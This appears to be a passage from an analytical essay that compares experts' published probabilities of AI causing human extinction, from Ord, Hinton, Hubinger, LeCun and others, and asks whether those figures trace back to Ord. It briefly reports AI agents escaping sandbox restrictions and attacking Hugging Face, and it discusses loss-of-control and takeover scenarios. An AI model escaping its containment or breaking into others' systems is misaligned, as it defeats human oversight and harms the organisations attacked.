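In December 2024 an interviewer on BBC Radio 4 asked Hinton whether he had changed his estimate of the danger. He said not really, and gave a range of 10 to 20 percent. Okezone's Indonesian report *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024) presents this as the chance of human extinction within thirty years, and as a rise from the 10 percent he had given about a year earlier. Eleftheros Typos' Greek report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* describes it as the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity. Both quote Hinton's answer, which mentions neither an outcome nor a deadline, so readers depend on the journalists for those details.

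In September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight* whether there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He replied that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knew how to give a sensible one. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent. His answer is weaker than a forecast of his own because he was accepting a figure that Derbyshire had suggested.

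Hinton told the same programme that his estimate was once 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and is now perhaps ten or fewer. The headline of Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) connects these estimates with extinction, but he was probably describing when AI will become more intelligent than people.

Hinton explained what he means by the range at a press event in October 2026. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he placed himself between deniers who put the chance of extinction at zero and prophets of doom who put it at 99 percent. He wanted the number to convey that the danger is serious and that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing. In another Austrian interview, which Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* summarises, he gave humanity an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival. Used this way, "10 to 20 percent" means little more than "unlikely, but much too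 likely to ignore", and someone who said 5 or 30 percent could mean the same.

### Amodei, Musk and Turner

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeats the figure next to Hinton's estimate of extinction, although Amodei's phrase could also cover a permanent dictatorship or a disaster from which humanity recovers. eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate* gives his figure as 10 to 25 percent, and reports that in 2024 Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 20 percent.

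Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military, put his P(doom) at 25 percent in a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Turner thinks technical work on alignment is going better than expected, yet his figure is two and a half times Ord's. The two estimates are hard to compare because the interview covered misuse of AI as well as misalignment, and Ord may not have counted misuse.

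### Hubinger's statement of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years pretraining language models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to produce one.

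Hubinger was giving a personal view, not a company forecast, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out. He later said the risk from existing models was low, so his estimate depends on what companies build over the next ten years.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many people read Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or an attempt to advertise the power of Anthropic's products shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The advertising theory doesn't fit well with the rest of Hubinger's reply, since a company gains little when an employee announces that it has no plan to control its future products. It also doesn't explain why Hinton, who left Google in 2023, gives similar numbers.

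The software engineer Jake Gold objected to the number more than the warning. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that when the head of an alignment team says "10%", the public assumes an expert has measured something. He added that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that people in such jobs often know little about biology, infrastructure or government, which affect whether an AI system could kill everyone.

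The point about narrow expertise is fair, and it also applies to Ord's account of how an AI system might take over. The point about age is weaker, since Hinton is 78 and found the same figure reasonable. Gold wants people to describe the danger without a number, which would bring back the ambiguity Ord used numbers in his book to avoid.

Axios reported that inside an AI company a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders compare it with a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash. An aircraft engineer would base such odds on test results and crash records. Hubinger's figure has no comparable basis, so the comparison makes it sound more precise than it is. The comparison still shows why people were alarmed, because even a vague risk of about that size would be intolerable in an aircraft.

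In the essay *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist who writes as hegemon describes what followed as a bidding war, with each new speaker offering higher odds. The writer accepts percentages for AI risk only as levels of personal confidence and argues that even tiny odds of extinction would deserve study.

The *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford doubted that such estimates help people decide anything. In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026), he recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Its planners did not ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would have misled them. Similarly, a correct probability of extinction would not help a government decide whether to guard against engineered viruses, cyberattacks or a loss of control.

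Harford prefers forecasts of smaller disasters that people can check. He cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Extinction should be less likely still, so these forecasts imply a risk of extinction well below Hubinger's estimate, though they too have not been tested against a disaster of that size.

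During the dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor republished their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of two years earlier. They do not expect to persuade safety researchers to stop using probabilities, and they do not accuse anyone of trying to mislead. Narayanan also advises a panel that forecasts other questions about AI.

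### Researchers who say zero or give no number

LeCun is the most prominent researcher at the other end of the range. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed poor design, saying that the agents did what people had asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky.

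If he is right about the sandboxes, better engineering could prevent similar attacks. But his remark that the agents were following instructions does little to weaken Ord's argument, which is about systems that pursue a goal people gave them in ways people did not want.

*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), a French summary of LeCun's views, puts his probability of an existential catastrophe near zero. He thinks language models do not understand the physical world and that making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. His older argument is that the wish to dominate is a human trait, which he traces to evolution. He also expects developers to build future systems around specific goals with guardrails.

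These reasons affect different parts of Ord's calculation. Doubts about language models could lower the one-in-two chance that more intelligent AI arrives, but they cannot take it near zero over a hundred years, because LeCun expects AI to reach the intelligence of a rat, then a dog, and eventually a human. A near-zero total therefore has to rest on his confidence in guardrails and on the claim about domination. Ord's argument needs only a system for which control is useful in reaching some other goal, which LeCun's point about evolution does not rule out.

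Sepp Hochreiter, a machine learning professor in Linz, Austria, gave a similar answer without a figure. In trend's *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, he said that he saw no risk of extinction, because AI has no will of its own and does only what people teach it. He compared it to a car or a computer, and added that people kill people and that AI might make this more efficient. His answer mainly rejects the scenario that Ord fears most, but it leaves open the possibility of catastrophe through misuse.

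Others who are worried have also avoided numbers. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Of all these statements, his describes the outcome closest to Ord's, but he didn't say how likely people are to build superintelligence without that alignment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon had exaggerated what AI would do soon. He still found Coxon's account of the two companies plausible and disconcerting, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

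| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | 20% | AI destroys humanity | Not reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction, in most accounts | 30 years, in press reports |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not reported |
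| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 10 years, from the question |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | None | Permanent loss of control, if alignment does not improve | None |
| Alex Turner | 2026 | 25% | "Doom" | Not reported |
| Sepp Hochreiter | 2026 | None, sees no risk | Human extinction | None |
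| Yann LeCun | October 2026 | Near zero | Existential catastrophe | None |

### Converting between time limits

The same percentage means very different things over ten years and over a hundred. If the risk is the same every year, and a person gives probability p for a period of t years, the probability for T years is:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>T/t</sup>

With Hubinger's 10 percent risk in a decade, the chance of surviving one decade is 0.9 and the chance of surviving ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 0.35. That leaves about a 65 percent chance of extinction within a century. The table applies the formula to three of the speakers, treating Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" as exactly 10 percent.

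| Stated estimate | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in 10 years | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| Hinton in 2024, low end, 10% in 30 years | 3.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Hinton in 2024, high end, 20% in 30 years | 7% | 20% | 52% |
| Ord, 10% in 100 years | 1% | 3% | 10% |

On this assumption Hubinger's yearly risk is about ten times Ord's, though both say "ten percent".

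Constant risk is only an illustrative assumption, and none of these people holds it. Hubinger thinks that today's models pose little risk, so most of his 10 percent must fall later in the decade. The risk after that depends on how the arrival of superintelligence goes. If people keep control through that period and learn how to make such systems safe, the yearly risk could drop sharply. Risks of 10 percent in the first decade, 5 percent in the second, 2 percent in the third and none after that combine to about 16 percent for the century, a quarter of what the formula gives. The risk could also keep rising if more and more groups learn to build dangerous systems.

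Hubinger is more pessimistic than Ord if the extinction he has in mind comes from unaligned AI, as his remarks about alignment suggest. He puts the chance of extinction by 2036 above 10 percent. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and Ord's period runs to 2120, so Hubinger's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI over that period must also be above 10 percent. Amodei's 25 percent can't be compared with Ord's estimate in this way, because it may include outcomes that Ord would not count. It also has no deadline, so it could refer to a longer or shorter period than Ord's.

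### Whether the number came from Ord

None of the news reports of these statements quotes a speaker crediting Ord. This is weak evidence against his influence, because people rarely cite books in social media posts or radio interviews. A figure can also quickly become separated from the person who gave it. L'Express's later article on the September dispute, *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, attributes Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent in ten years to Coxon.

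The clearest evidence that a speaker reused Ord's estimate would be a citation or the speaker's own account of where the number came from. Weaker evidence would be features peculiar to Ord, such as his hundred-year period, his broad definition of catastrophe or his multiplication of one in two by one in five. None of the statements in the table has these features. Hubinger and Hinton spoke of extinction and used much shorter periods. A British prime minister quoted Ord's book in a speech to the United Nations, but that doesn't show where AI researchers got their figures. By 2026 they could just as easily have picked up ten percent from the slogan about half of AI researchers.

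To show independent agreement, a researcher would need a record of their reasoning from before they saw Ord's estimate, or at least an argument that produces a number without relying on it. Shah comes closest, because he gave his one in ten in August 2019, before the book appeared, but he belonged to the same small community as the alignment researchers whose views Ord used. Hinton's reasons, such as the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, are similar to Ord's comparison of humans and chimpanzees. He could easily have thought of them himself, but like Ord's comparison, they don't lead to 10 percent.

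If speakers were drawn to round numbers, their answers would cluster at 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent, with few at 7 or 13, and a speaker's figure would barely change with the deadline. Every figure above zero in the table of speakers is a multiple of five, and ten percent appears with deadlines of ten, thirty and a hundred years. Hinton gave 10 to 20 percent for what the press described as thirty years, then found 10 percent reasonable for ten. He now expects dangerous AI sooner, which is a reason to raise his ten-year estimate, but he may also have accepted 10 percent because the interviewer suggested it or because it is a convenient number. Asking researchers for separate ten-year and hundred-year estimates, in random order and without suggesting a figure, would help distinguish these explanations.

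The resemblance to Ord is also less striking than it looks, because he usually rounded to the nearest power of ten. Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Turner all agree with him at that level of precision, but people could do so without influencing one another. The available evidence does not establish that any of them took the number from Ord. It fits several people using the same convenient number to express a shared, vague belief that the danger is real but less likely than not.

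### What Ord has said since

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI. He said that he had rounded his figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had "moved that far". He thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he saw no clear direction in the many changes related to AI.

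Some of those changes were reassuring. In 2020 the leading route to general AI was reinforcement learning, with systems that learned to win games against any opponent and knew nothing of human values. By 2024 it was language models, which are not agents unless people make them so, and the scenario in Ord's book no longer applied directly. These models had also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about how people treat one another. Ord concluded that the difficulty was no longer giving AI enough information about ethics but making it care. He thought that systems trained on human text might level off near human ability, at least until someone found a new approach.

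He worried that the once cautious AI laboratories had come to depend on very large companies, which supplied the computing power needed to train language models but wanted products quickly. He feared that a race between these companies would lead to riskier releases and make it harder for a laboratory to stop if its systems became too dangerous. He weighed these concerns against the growing interest of governments, including an international summit in Britain and new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

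The most reassuring of these points has since become weaker, because it relies on AI systems not being agents and companies are now building systems that are. Ord expected people to make powerful agents out of language models, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that companies' agents can now break into another company's computers. The attack does not show that such agents want power for themselves.

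Ord's total could also stay the same while his estimates of its parts changed. If he now gave an 80 percent chance that AI more intelligent than humanity arrives within the century, and a 12.5 percent chance that humanity then loses its future, the product would still be 10 percent. He would, however, be much more confident about arrival and much less worried about what follows. In the talk he gave no new figure for either part.

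Ord has continued to discuss AI in interviews, including one with Wiblin in July 2026. The description of another interview, Faggella's *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape*, mentions changes in how companies train and deploy models that could alter the pace of progress towards AGI, but gives no probability. Ord's last documented position on the estimate is from February 2024, and it is not known whether he would still say one in ten.
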